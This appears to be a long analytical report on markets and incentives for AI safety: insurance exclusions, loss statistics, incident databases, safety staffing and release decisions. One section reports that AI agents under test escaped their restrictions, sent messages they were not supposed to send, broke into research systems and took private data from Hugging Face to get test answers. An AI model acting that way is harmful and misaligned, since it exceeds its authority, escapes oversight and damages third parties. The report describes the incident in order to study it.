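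Responsibility also became unclear when one company used another's model. Richards and colleagues found no responses from large developers in cases where other businesses had deployed their language models. After a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it. Responsibility is even harder to assign for anonymous deepfakes, because the victim may be unable to find either the developer or the person who made the image, and so may have no one to sue. Public anger over such cases led lawmakers to propose new rules.

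Courts sometimes force organizations to change how they use AI. After three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, the Detroit police added safeguards to their use of facial recognition but continued to defend the technology.

The sample behind these patterns is biased, because journalists favour surprising stories and a few people submitted many of the reports. Companies may also have compensated some people privately. Even so, the companies that could buy AI ethics products seem to face little pressure over many of the harms those products might prevent.

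### How insurers price and exclude AI

Insurance can turn the risk of a lawsuit into a yearly premium. If an insurer charges $100,000 for a policy but only $70,000 if the customer has tested its AI system, the customer has reason to pay up to $30,000 for testing even if it thinks an accident is unlikely.

For years, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because nothing in them excluded AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how insurers are ending this "silent" coverage. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley wrote a wider exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It excludes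 claims arising from almost any use of AI, including a failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

American regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers filed, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). The approval rate does not show how many policies now exclude AI. In July an expert who had helped draft the standard exclusions did not know how many insurers were using them, and some may hold back because customers dislike losing coverage. An official at the insurer Munich Re expects companies that lose coverage to buy separate policies, creating "repurchase demand".

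Several insurance policies for AI risks are already available. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists one from Armilla that pays up to $25 million and one for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company that pays up to $50 million. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy for smaller American businesses that starts in January 2027. It applies when, for example, an agent exceeds its authority, exposes data or discriminates against someone. It can pay for the investigation, money the agent sent to a fraudster, and claims from people the system harmed.

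Some insurers make safety work a condition of coverage. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties its policy to the AIUC-1 certificate. The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to obtain such a policy, after a certification process with more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other difficult situations (InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*). The start-up Harbor plans to monitor a customer's agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026)). Insurers that cover employers against workers' claims increasingly ask for documented controls on bias, which gives employers a financial reason to buy an AI ethics product.

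This demand is still small. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes total premiums for dedicated AI liability policies as "immaterial". To price a policy, an insurer has to estimate how often losses will happen and how large they will be. A crop policy can pay out when a public weather station records an agreed amount of rain, but a model's error rate changes with the test, the version and how a business uses it. Nobody has yet established how a given error rate translates into claims.

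Pricing is harder when many customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. But if all the customers use one model and a single fault affects them all at once, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital. This may be partly why Flo and Rudolf could not find a reinsurer.

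Current policy limits are also low compared with the damage a catastrophe could cause. Even a $50 million limit is only 5% of the $1 billion in damage that would count as catastrophic in Illinois. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer policies worth billions by 2030, but only if the industry cooperates on standards, incident data and models of extreme losses.

### The comparison with cybersecurity

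About 20 years ago, insurers realised that ordinary policies were paying for hacks and data breaches they hadn't priced in. They excluded these losses and began selling separate cyber insurance. Lyons sees the same pattern in AI, but happening faster. Ralston's comparison with a $300 billion cybersecurity industry rests on a similar expectation that costly failures will create buyers.

The comparison with cybersecurity is closest when the buyer is also the victim. A company that loses its files to hackers has an obvious reason to improve its security, and so does one whose AI agent deletes a database or pays a fraudster. HiddenLayer's and Apollo's products address these losses. But when a biased hiring tool rejects an applicant, the employer may lose nothing unless the applicant discovers the bias and sues.

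Publicity helped cybersecurity too. Laws in California and then elsewhere forced companies to tell people when hackers had taken their personal data, so customers learned which companies had failed. Illinois developers will have to report critical AI safety incidents to state officials within 72 hours, but the reports are exempt from freedom of information requests. From 2029 the state will publish anonymous summaries. These could help insurers estimate risks, but they will put less pressure on individual developers.

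Existing security products may not solve the problems AI creates. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, reports a claim by Erin Kenneally that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If that is right, companies will need specialised AI products. But Kenneally's company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, and a chatbot giving bad advice is little evidence of demand for tools that stop hackers.

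Demand for the AI safety products closest to security, such as tools for monitoring agents, will probably develop most like demand for cybersecurity. Demand for fairness testing depends more on lawsuits and regulation. Protection against catastrophes has no close parallel, because a market created by costly failures would form only after a catastrophe.

### Buying compliance without safety

Critics of compliance markets object that a company can buy the right documents and remain as dangerous as before. The Illinois law makes this possible because a developer writes the framework that its auditor checks. A developer could promise only to consider appropriate measures if a model gives expert help with a biological weapon, which is easier to keep than a promise to delay the model. Because developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, the law may encourage them to promise less.

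The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor's payment cannot depend on the result, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Certification has similar weaknesses, and a company can meet some of the safety controls in AIUC-1 with documents alone. In Europe, a company could keep six months of logs without anyone studying them, even if they contained evidence that its hiring tool treats women unfairly. The company does have a separate duty to monitor the system.

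Defenders of audits can reply that the Illinois auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls, explain any important failure to comply and sign the report. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. A developer that promised a dangerous-capability test and never ran it would risk public exposure as well as a fine. Records can also help victims, since an applicant's lawyer can use logs that would otherwise have disappeared.

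Insurers have a reason to reject worthless certificates, because they pay when a certified system fails. But an insurer that also tests its customers is not an independent source of evidence about their safety, as Insurance Thought Leadership points out.

The reply is convincing about developers that break their promises, but much less so about developers that promise too little. An auditor can catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised to run, but Illinois would have to set its own minimum safety requirements to catch one that never promised the test.

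## Loss records comparing AI with other software harms

Insurers struggle to price AI liability partly because they have few past losses to work from. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) provides a little of the missing data. It covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center and is the first in the series to document criminals' use of AI, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). People mentioned AI in 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints the centre received in 2025. Losses were $893 million in the complaints that mentioned AI and $20.877 billion overall.

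Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of losses. Their average loss was about $39,900, compared with $20,700 overall.

### AI in reported internet crime

The average loss is about twice as high in complaints that mention AI, mostly because more of them involve investment fraud, in which criminals persuade people to put money into false schemes. Investment fraud is expensive with or without AI, and it makes up 19% of the complaints that mention AI but only 7% of all complaints. Without it, the average loss is about $14,500 where the complaint mentions AI and $13,100 overall.

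| Type of crime | All losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% |
| False technical support | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% |
| Personal data breach | $1,315m | $19m | 1.4% |
| Romance and similar fraud | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |
| Data breach at an organisation | $435m | $4m | 1.0% |
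| All complaints | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% |

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it contains any reference to AI. The label could cover a complaint from someone who lost money to a fake trading company that advertised an AI trading program, even if the criminals used no AI. It also covers cases in which AI made little difference to the loss, such as when a criminal used a chatbot to write messages but might have written equally persuasive ones without it.

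Many victims never find out that a criminal used AI. The FBI describes fraudsters who use it to generate thousands of different conversations, but each victim sees only one. In business email compromise, criminals take over or imitate an email account to trick a company into sending them money. An accountant who receives a well-written request for payment can't tell whether a chatbot wrote it, which may be why only 135 of 24,768 complaints about this fraud mention AI.

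The FBI compares the $632 million of AI-related investment fraud with the total of more than $8 billion and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI is involved. But the gap could also mean that most investment fraudsters do not use AI.

These uncertainties greatly affect the estimate of AI-related losses. If AI played a part in half of all investment fraud, the estimate would be about $4.6 billion, or 22% of total losses. If AI caused only a quarter of the losses in complaints that mention it, the estimate would be $223 million, or 1.1%.

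Even an accurate figure would be poor evidence of demand for AI safety products. People aged 60 and over reported 39% of the AI-related losses, and a retired person who loses savings to a fake investment adviser is not a customer of the company whose model the criminal used. A firm that deploys AI agents can buy a monitor for them, but the monitor does not stop criminals from using other models.

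### Comparing breaches, trading failures and convictions

Data breaches are the easiest harm to compare with AI because the FBI collects both sets of figures in the same way. People and organisations reported $1.75 billion of losses from breaches in 2025, nearly twice the AI-related total. The two totals overlap slightly because $23 million of the breach losses came from complaints that mentioned AI.

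Both totals omit many losses. The FBI recorded only $32 million of losses from ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until someone pays. That figure normally excludes lost business, wages, equipment and outside help, and some organisations report no loss at all. A factory that refused to pay but closed for a week might add nothing to the total.

Knight Capital lost $440 million in a single software failure in 2012, about half the total losses reported to the FBI in AI-related complaints in all of 2025. The two figures cannot be compared directly, because one accident does not show how much such failures cost in a typical year.

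It is also unclear whether the Knight Capital loss should count as an AI loss. Arkoudas counts it as a failure of ordinary software, while *AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) uses it to illustrate how quickly a small error can grow in a poorly designed or monitored AI system. A broad definition of AI would include some automated trading.

The British Post Office's accounting software, which led to nearly a thousand convictions, is a better comparison for harm that built up over years. Measuring that harm in money would leave out most of what a conviction does to someone's life. The three false arrests in Detroit were a similar harm, caused by facial recognition. The Post Office scandal was far larger, but the Detroit count covers only one city, not all false arrests from facial recognition.

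The FBI's data on sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images of their victims, show that money is a poor measure of distress. People under 20 made 11,316 reports and lost an average of $115, while people aged 60 and over made 6,121 reports and lost an average of about $2,400. The older group's average loss was about 21 times as large, but the crime clearly does not hurt them 21 times as much. These reports include cases with and without AI.

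Other harms do not appear in crime figures. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool has probably lost income, but may never know it and has no crime to report. The FBI's figures also exclude the 346 deaths in the two Boeing crashes. A fair comparison would have to count deaths, discrimination and distress separately from financial losses.

### How incident databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database, which Richards and colleagues used to study how companies respond to failures, includes harms that cost nobody any money. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) counted more than 1,200 incidents and near misses in the database since its launch in November 2020. Booth (2026) explains in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that members of the public submit news reports and editors combine those about the same event into one entry.

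The database entries vary in how much harm they represent. Hoffmann notes that some describe a single case, while others combine several related cases because journalists reported them as one story. By one estimate, Grok produced 6,700 sexualised images an hour during the episode that led xAI to restrict it. A database could count that whole episode as one incident, and count the Air Canada chatbot's mistake about a fare as one incident too.

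Reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth, and by October the 2025 total had already passed that of 2024. This does not show that AI became more dangerous to use, because the counts are not adjusted for how much people used it. If reports grew by half while use tripled, reports per use would fall by half.

Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that part of the increase reflects greater media interest. Journalists cover only some of the harm, and people submit only some of that coverage to the database. Reports of discrimination by AI fell in 2025, which could mean there was less discrimination or that reporters had moved on to deepfakes. A language model classified the reports behind that trend, and researchers have not fully validated its results.

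Databases are more useful for finding out how harm happens. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar public collection, all involving AI that generates text, images, audio or video. Two researchers read every case and recorded who was harmed, the kind of harm and what had gone wrong. They practised on a tenth of the cases, worked separately on the rest, and discussed disagreements until they agreed.

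In 198 of the incidents (40%), someone deliberately used AI to harm others. In 56 (11%), the AI presented false information as fact. Most incidents harmed people or organisations that had not chosen to use the system, such as the subject of a fake video. When users were harmed, false information was the most common cause.

These percentages describe reported harms, and Li and colleagues warn that their collection probably does not represent real-world harm. Deepfakes make good news stories, and employees who secretly use AI at work have reason to hide it. Slow harms, such as a loss of critical thinking, rarely produce a single event to report. The researchers also assumed the worst when a report left the outcome unclear. In one case, a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, and the researchers assumed the decision was wrong.

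An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues, covering 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI, found that most harmed the person using the system and most involved no malice. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which makes impersonation easy. Method may also have contributed, because the earlier study used language models to classify its cases.

If the newer pattern is even roughly right, most of the harm falls on people whom buyers of AI products have little reason to protect. Li and colleagues conclude that developers will rarely protect these people either unless an outside body rewards or requires it.

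### What executives say AI has cost them

EY (2025), which sells auditing and consulting services, surveyed 975 senior executives in July and August 2025. All had some responsibility for AI at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Ninety-nine per cent said their organisation had lost money because of AI-related risks, and 64% put the loss above $1 million. EY estimated the average loss at $4.4 million, or $4.3 billion for the whole sample.

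EY counted a wide range of problems as AI risks. The most common were breaches of AI regulations (57% of organisations), harm to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk* reports that, of the 100 British companies in the survey, 52% said high energy use had affected their sustainability goals and 53% reported poor training data. The reported losses could therefore include the cost of excess electricity use as well as the cost of a chatbot misleading customers.

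Such a broad definition makes it less surprising that almost every company reported a loss. Executives would also have to decide how much of a disappointing project's cost to blame on AI, and two people at the same company might give very different answers. For a company with $1 billion in annual revenue, $4.4 million is 0.44% of revenue, and for a larger company the share is smaller.

The executives may not have been good judges of AI risk either. In the same survey, only 12% correctly matched controls to all five risks EY described.

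EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* reports that companies that had defined principles for responsible AI experienced 30% fewer risks. As with Gartner's survey of governance platforms, the difference may come mostly from how careful the companies already were. EY also has a clear interest in the result, because it advises companies to strengthen their governance and sells help with doing so.

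By Gordon and Loeb's rule of thumb, these 975 companies would have reason to spend up to $1.6 billion a year on better protection if the $4.3 billion were a normal year's losses and that protection could prevent them. That is more than half of what Gartner expected the world to spend on securing AI in 2026. Large companies may be spending far too little, but security products such as prompt injection filters probably cannot prevent many of the losses in the survey, including electricity costs.

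### Better records from banks

Large American banks must report operational losses, such as those from fraud, failed systems and mistreated customers, to the Federal Reserve. These confidential reports include major events that public sources often miss. McLemore and Mihov combined them with data on staff at 36 banking groups, using the share of employees with AI skills to measure each bank's investment in AI.

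Banks that invested more in AI lost more. An increase of one standard deviation in AI investment went with 24% higher quarterly losses. For the median bank in the sample, with about $174 billion in assets, that was an extra $12 million a quarter. Fraud by outsiders, problems with customers and products, and system failures drove the increase. Severe, rare losses also became more frequent, and banks with weak risk management suffered most.

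A bank might hire AI specialists and lose more money for some unrelated reason. To account for this, McLemore and Mihov relied on the fact that some banks had long recruited from universities with strong AI research. When those universities began producing more AI graduates, these banks could hire them more easily, regardless of their losses. The increase in AI staff that came from this advantage also predicted higher losses.

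This study is stronger evidence than EY's survey because its losses come from records that banks and the Federal Reserve check, but it doesn't identify which losses AI caused. It also compares banks that invested more in AI with banks that invested less, so it doesn't show whether a big investment in other new software would have led to similar losses.

Most industries have no comparable records. *Mapping the unknown* (Alfi and Cone, 2026) reports that nobody knows the full cost of AI incidents because nobody tracks them consistently. Alfi and Cone work for the research firm Oxford Economics, which worked with the technology company HCLTech to review published research and the official filings of American financial companies. The filings described AI risks in general terms and gave little information about how often incidents had happened or how serious they had been.

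Oxford Economics proposes a standard way to record incidents. A company would note the type of incident, its cause, its direct and indirect costs, the kind of AI involved and the part of the business that used it. For example, a bank might record that a language model in its lending department had misjudged loan applications because of bad data. Refunds would be a direct cost and lost customers an indirect one. With enough records, an insurer could estimate how often lending models fail and what a failure costs.

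The framework faces two obstacles. Oxford Economics has not yet tested it with people who work in the industry, and companies have little reason to publish their failures unless forced to.

### Should spending follow recorded losses?

Because the records are so poor, one cautious approach is to give AI attention in proportion to the damage it has already done. AI accounts for 4.3% of recorded losses, so it would get a similarly small share of the money until the record changes. Arkoudas's comparison with ordinary software points in this direction. Money spent on AI safety can't be used to fix other dangerous software. Predictions of harm are also often wrong, and people who sell protection or seek grants benefit from alarming ones.

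Li and colleagues argue that, among AI harms, society should give priority to those that have already happened, because these are likely to continue and can build up into something worse. They accept that long-term planning requires some investment in studying threats to human survival. Hoffmann adds that harm has so far been only weakly related to how capable a model is. Simple systems built for one purpose have caused much of it, so rules that cover only the most advanced models would miss many cases.

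This approach has the advantages of directing attention to people who are already suffering and not depending on forecasts, but the proportion is harder to calculate than it seems.

Gartner forecast $247.5 billion of information security spending for 2026, and 4.3% of that is $10.6 billion, almost four times what it expected organisations to spend on securing AI. Taken literally, the argument for restraint would imply a large increase in spending on AI security.

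Most of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures came from fraud against individuals, which products for securing a company's AI do not prevent. Those products are more relevant to data breaches at organisations, where complaints that mention AI account for only 1.0% of losses. Securing AI already receives about 1.1% of security spending. Matching AI's share of spending to its share of losses could therefore justify quadrupling the money if all AI-related losses count, or leaving it unchanged if only data breaches do.

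### Growth and repair

Past losses are also a poor guide when a technology is spreading quickly. The FBI's total for internet crime losses rose by 26% in 2025. If AI-related losses doubled every year while other losses kept rising by 26% a year, AI's share would grow from 4.3% to about 15% in three years. The growth rate of AI-related losses is unknown because the FBI has counted them for only one year, but a company choosing protection for the next three years still has to estimate it.

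Harm from AI may grow more slowly than its use, because safeguards may improve and AI can also prevent losses. McLemore and Mihov cite research in which banks that adopted AI had fewer bad loans.

Short loss records are least informative about tail risk. The finding that banks with more AI had severe losses more often is useful evidence about that risk, but a severe loss for one bank is far smaller than the catastrophes that worry many AI safety researchers.

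AI also differs from ordinary software in how people repair it. When an accounting program adds up a column wrongly, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines, correct them and add a test to catch the fault if it returns. A language model's behaviour comes from training on more text than anyone could read, and developers usually cannot trace a bad answer to particular passages. They can retrain the model until it passes their tests, but a slightly different question may bring the bad answer back.

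This is a reason to expect AI faults to last longer, and a record of faults that programmers could fix may understate them. The difference is less important than it might seem, because correctable errors can also last for years if nobody in charge admits to them, as in the Post Office case. A developer that can't explain a model's behaviour can also still restrict the model's access and monitor what it does.

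### The Hugging Face incident

The FBI's figures do not measure the kind of harm involved in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI was running its hacking tests with many of its usual safeguards turned off, but had meant to keep the models off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents got around the restrictions, exchanged messages they were not supposed to be able to send, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. They also obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face.

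The agents could not solve some of the test problems and went looking for the answers elsewhere. No person had told them to attack Hugging Face. Some agents wrote that the activity was unethical and refused to take part, but others continued.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI linked the intrusion to one of its models after its security team noticed unusual activity. If OpenAI had not investigated, an incident database might have listed the developer as unknown, as it does for more than a third of incidents since 2023.

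Earlier records mostly describe people who used AI to do harm, or AI that gave wrong answers. In this case, capable agents attacked another company while trying to complete an ordinary test. The FBI's report covers crimes that people commit, so a budget based on it would have included nothing for this kind of failure.

The financial cost is also a poor measure of how serious the incident was. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products, and has given no figure for its losses. Most of the cost it describes came from its response, which was to pause some training, move staff to safety and security work, and keep its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI would have recorded lower costs if it had carried on as before, even though that would have been more dangerous.

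One incident during a test cannot show how often similar incidents will happen in normal use. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also concluded that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That system was not monitoring these tests, although staff had seen some of the warning signs in late May.

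The incident supports arguments for spending on both AI safety and ordinary software security. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and expects other developers' models to have similar abilities soon, which is a reason to spend more on AI safety than past losses alone would justify. But much of the protection that OpenAI lacked that week already existed, and the agents got in through previously unknown flaws in ordinary software. Fixing those flaws would also have protected both companies against human hackers.

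## How AI developers weigh safety against products

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about 373 people working full-time on safety in early 2026, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) thinks spending on safety roles looks tiny compared with spending on more powerful systems.

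Developers often say that safety is a priority, but saying so requires little of them. How they use staff, computing power and time is better evidence of their priorities, although all three are hard to measure.

### Who counts as safety staff

Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that about 200 of the 373 people worked at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI, but objects that nobody has defined what the count includes. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted only technical safety researchers and found the equivalent of 15 working full-time at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. The OpenAI figures differ by a factor of about 13, probably more because of what each count includes than because of hiring.

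Any definition of safety work has to account for work that makes a model both safer and more useful. Suppose an engineer trains a coding agent to ask before it deletes files. This prevents accidents and also makes the agent easier to sell. A researcher could count the engineer as safety staff or treat the work as ordinary product development.

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked developers how many technical staff each safety team had and whether the team worked on immediate product safety or longer-term research. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number. It reported at least ten people, all working on product safety. OpenAI and Anthropic named their teams but did not say how many people were in them.

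Headcounts are also becoming less informative as AI does more of the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Safety teams may now get much more done with the same number of people, but so may teams that make models more capable.

### Ethics teams and a broken pledge

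Several large technology companies cut their ethics teams in 2022 and 2023. Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. Twitter dismissed nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team two months later, after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft's ethics and society team once had about 30 members. The company reduced it to about seven in October 2022 and closed it the following March. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording in which a Microsoft vice-president told the team that senior executives wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly.

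These companies were laying off thousands of other people at the time, and Microsoft kept a separate office that writes its rules for responsible AI. But the team it closed had helped product designers apply those rules.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team called Superalignment 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to work on controlling AI much more capable than people. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that it never came close to getting 20%. According to Tech Brew's summary, a later New Yorker investigation put the real share at 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

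OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into its four-year promise, after both team leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) names eight more researchers who left soon afterwards, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Most of the evidence about the chips comes from anonymous sources who may have been unhappy with the company, and the two investigations may have relied on some of the same people.

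The pledge was also too vague to enforce. Quartz reports that, according to one person who spoke to Fortune, OpenAI had never settled whether the pledge meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year. It also covered only computing power secured by July 2023, so its share of OpenAI's computing power would shrink as the company grew. If that computing power had grown tenfold, the full 20% would have been only 2% of the new total.

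### What Anthropic's 6% measures

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*).

The estimate covers one week and leaves out the computing power used to serve customers. If research and development used two-thirds of Anthropic's total computing power, safety work would have used 4% of that total. The figure also depends on what Anthropic counted as safety work, a problem it shares with the staff counts.

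A developer that gives safety research a small share of its computing power may still put considerable effort into it. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model. Ten researchers looking for signs of deception in a finished model may use far fewer chips than ten researchers training its successor.

Anthropic chose the measure partly because outsiders could check it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them about the same access as its own risk staff. Until they have checked the 6% figure, it rests on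 the company's own reporting.

According to the same disclosure, Anthropic's software flags about 100,000 records of work by the company's AI agents each week and sends the 50 or so most urgent, about one in 2,000, to a person for review. That may be enough if the software ranks the records well, but a serious problem that it ranks too low may never reach a person.

### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 ratings cover nine AI developers. Seven outside experts graded each developer in six areas, including risk assessment and whistleblower protection, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. They judged companies against a fixed standard and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute then averaged their grades into scores out of 4.3.

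| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of extremely capable AI. The reviewers thought even the best plans were inadequate, and objected that many were better at detecting dangerous behaviour than preventing it.

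The grades depend heavily on what companies publish. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four of the nine companies, including xAI and Mistral, did not answer the survey, and a secretive company may have better safeguards than its grade suggests. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

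Some of the survey answers are more useful than the grades. OpenAI said that outside safety testers finished their work only after it had made the model widely available to its own staff. The institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before giving staff access. A few weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

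### Restricting Mythos

Release decisions are better evidence of a developer's priorities than written policies because they can cost it sales. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking, and gave access only to selected users. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, according to the Future of Life Institute, and could write working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run.

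In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. Of the two interruptions, only the restriction on Mythos is evidence of how Anthropic weighs safety against sales, because the company chose it.

While it restricted access to Mythos, Anthropic gave up whatever it could have earned by selling the model to everyone. But Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access gives developers "the best of both worlds", because it keeps dangerous abilities away from most attackers while security companies compete to pay for them. The announcement also set off a rush to buy security tools. Anthropic could clearly afford the restriction. It still had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, according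 to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's filing for its public share offering.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI made a less profitable decision in August 2026 when it paused some of its model training. After the Hugging Face incident and strong results on 7 August from an unreleased model called Astra, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI then spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them for weaknesses by attacking them.

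OpenAI also introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work that adds about 20% to the computing power needed. OpenAI says it won't charge customers for the monitoring. Safety research budgets and counts of safety researchers may not reflect this safety spending.

OpenAI could still sell its existing models during the pause. It mainly lost time, while its rivals could carry on training. Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down.

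OpenAI said it had to meet higher standards of alignment, security and monitoring before continuing. Its actions fit that explanation, but they also fit an effort to protect its reputation after a public failure. OpenAI then released Astra in early September, about four weeks after the worrying results. How long it keeps its largest planned training run on hold will be better evidence of its priorities than its two-week pause in one kind of training.

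### Selling cyber-defence

Anthropic and OpenAI are also turning protection against AI-assisted hacking into a business. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026), an article in the newsletter Newcomer, predicts that it will become a major source of revenue for both. OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $40 billion by September, and Anthropic's was reportedly more than $65 billion. Both need to keep growing quickly before they sell shares, but some large customers have begun to watch their spending. Uber, for example, has cut its cost per 1,000 requests to AI models by almost 34% from its peak.

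Dotan and colleagues imagine tense conversations inside both companies between people worried about safety and people worried about revenue, and suggest that both groups can agree on cyber-defence. This is speculation, but it makes sense, because safety researchers want hospitals to find the holes in their software before criminals do, and salespeople can charge hospitals for the search. Research into whether a model hides its goals is harder to agree on, because it may delay a release and has few obvious customers.

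Dotan and colleagues argue that the danger from AI is "a cybersecurity problem" for anyone who neither builds the most advanced models nor makes high-level policy, and say the founders they interviewed were thinking about this. Erik Bernhardsson, co-founder of the AI infrastructure company Modal, said someone can now exploit a weakness in a system within a few hours. Modal uses AI models to do some of the work of expensive security consultants. Jean-Denis Greze of Town, which makes an AI assistant, said constant security monitoring used to cost more than it was worth but no longer does.

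This is a sensible way for a start-up to set priorities, since hackers are probably the AI danger most likely to cost it money soon. But better defences do nothing about sexualised deepfakes or biased hiring tools. Such defences could limit the damage if a developer lost control of a model, but would not make the model safer.

The demand may not last, either. One founder told Newcomer that many of the flaws these tools find are in older software. Companies might spend heavily for a few years to clean it up and much less after that.

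#### Protection from the people who create the danger

A developer that sells cyber-defence has a conflict of interest. More capable models can help attackers as well as defenders, so a developer that improves its models also increases demand for its protection. It also has a reason to publicise the danger. On the day OpenAI released Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, led a separate session on the model's cybersecurity abilities, the same kind of abilities that had worried the company a month earlier. An analyst told Cybersecurity Dive that AI companies need people to buy subscriptions and use tokens, and that selling security tools is one way to get them to do so.

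The developers respond that the danger will come whether or not they sell protection. OpenAI argues that advanced hacking abilities are unlikely to stay limited to a few actors. If so, defenders need them early, and withholding them would help only attackers who could get similar models elsewhere. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says defenders should have broad access, but that access should increase with trust and safeguards. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic joined more than 100 other companies in an open letter urging governments and businesses to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026)).

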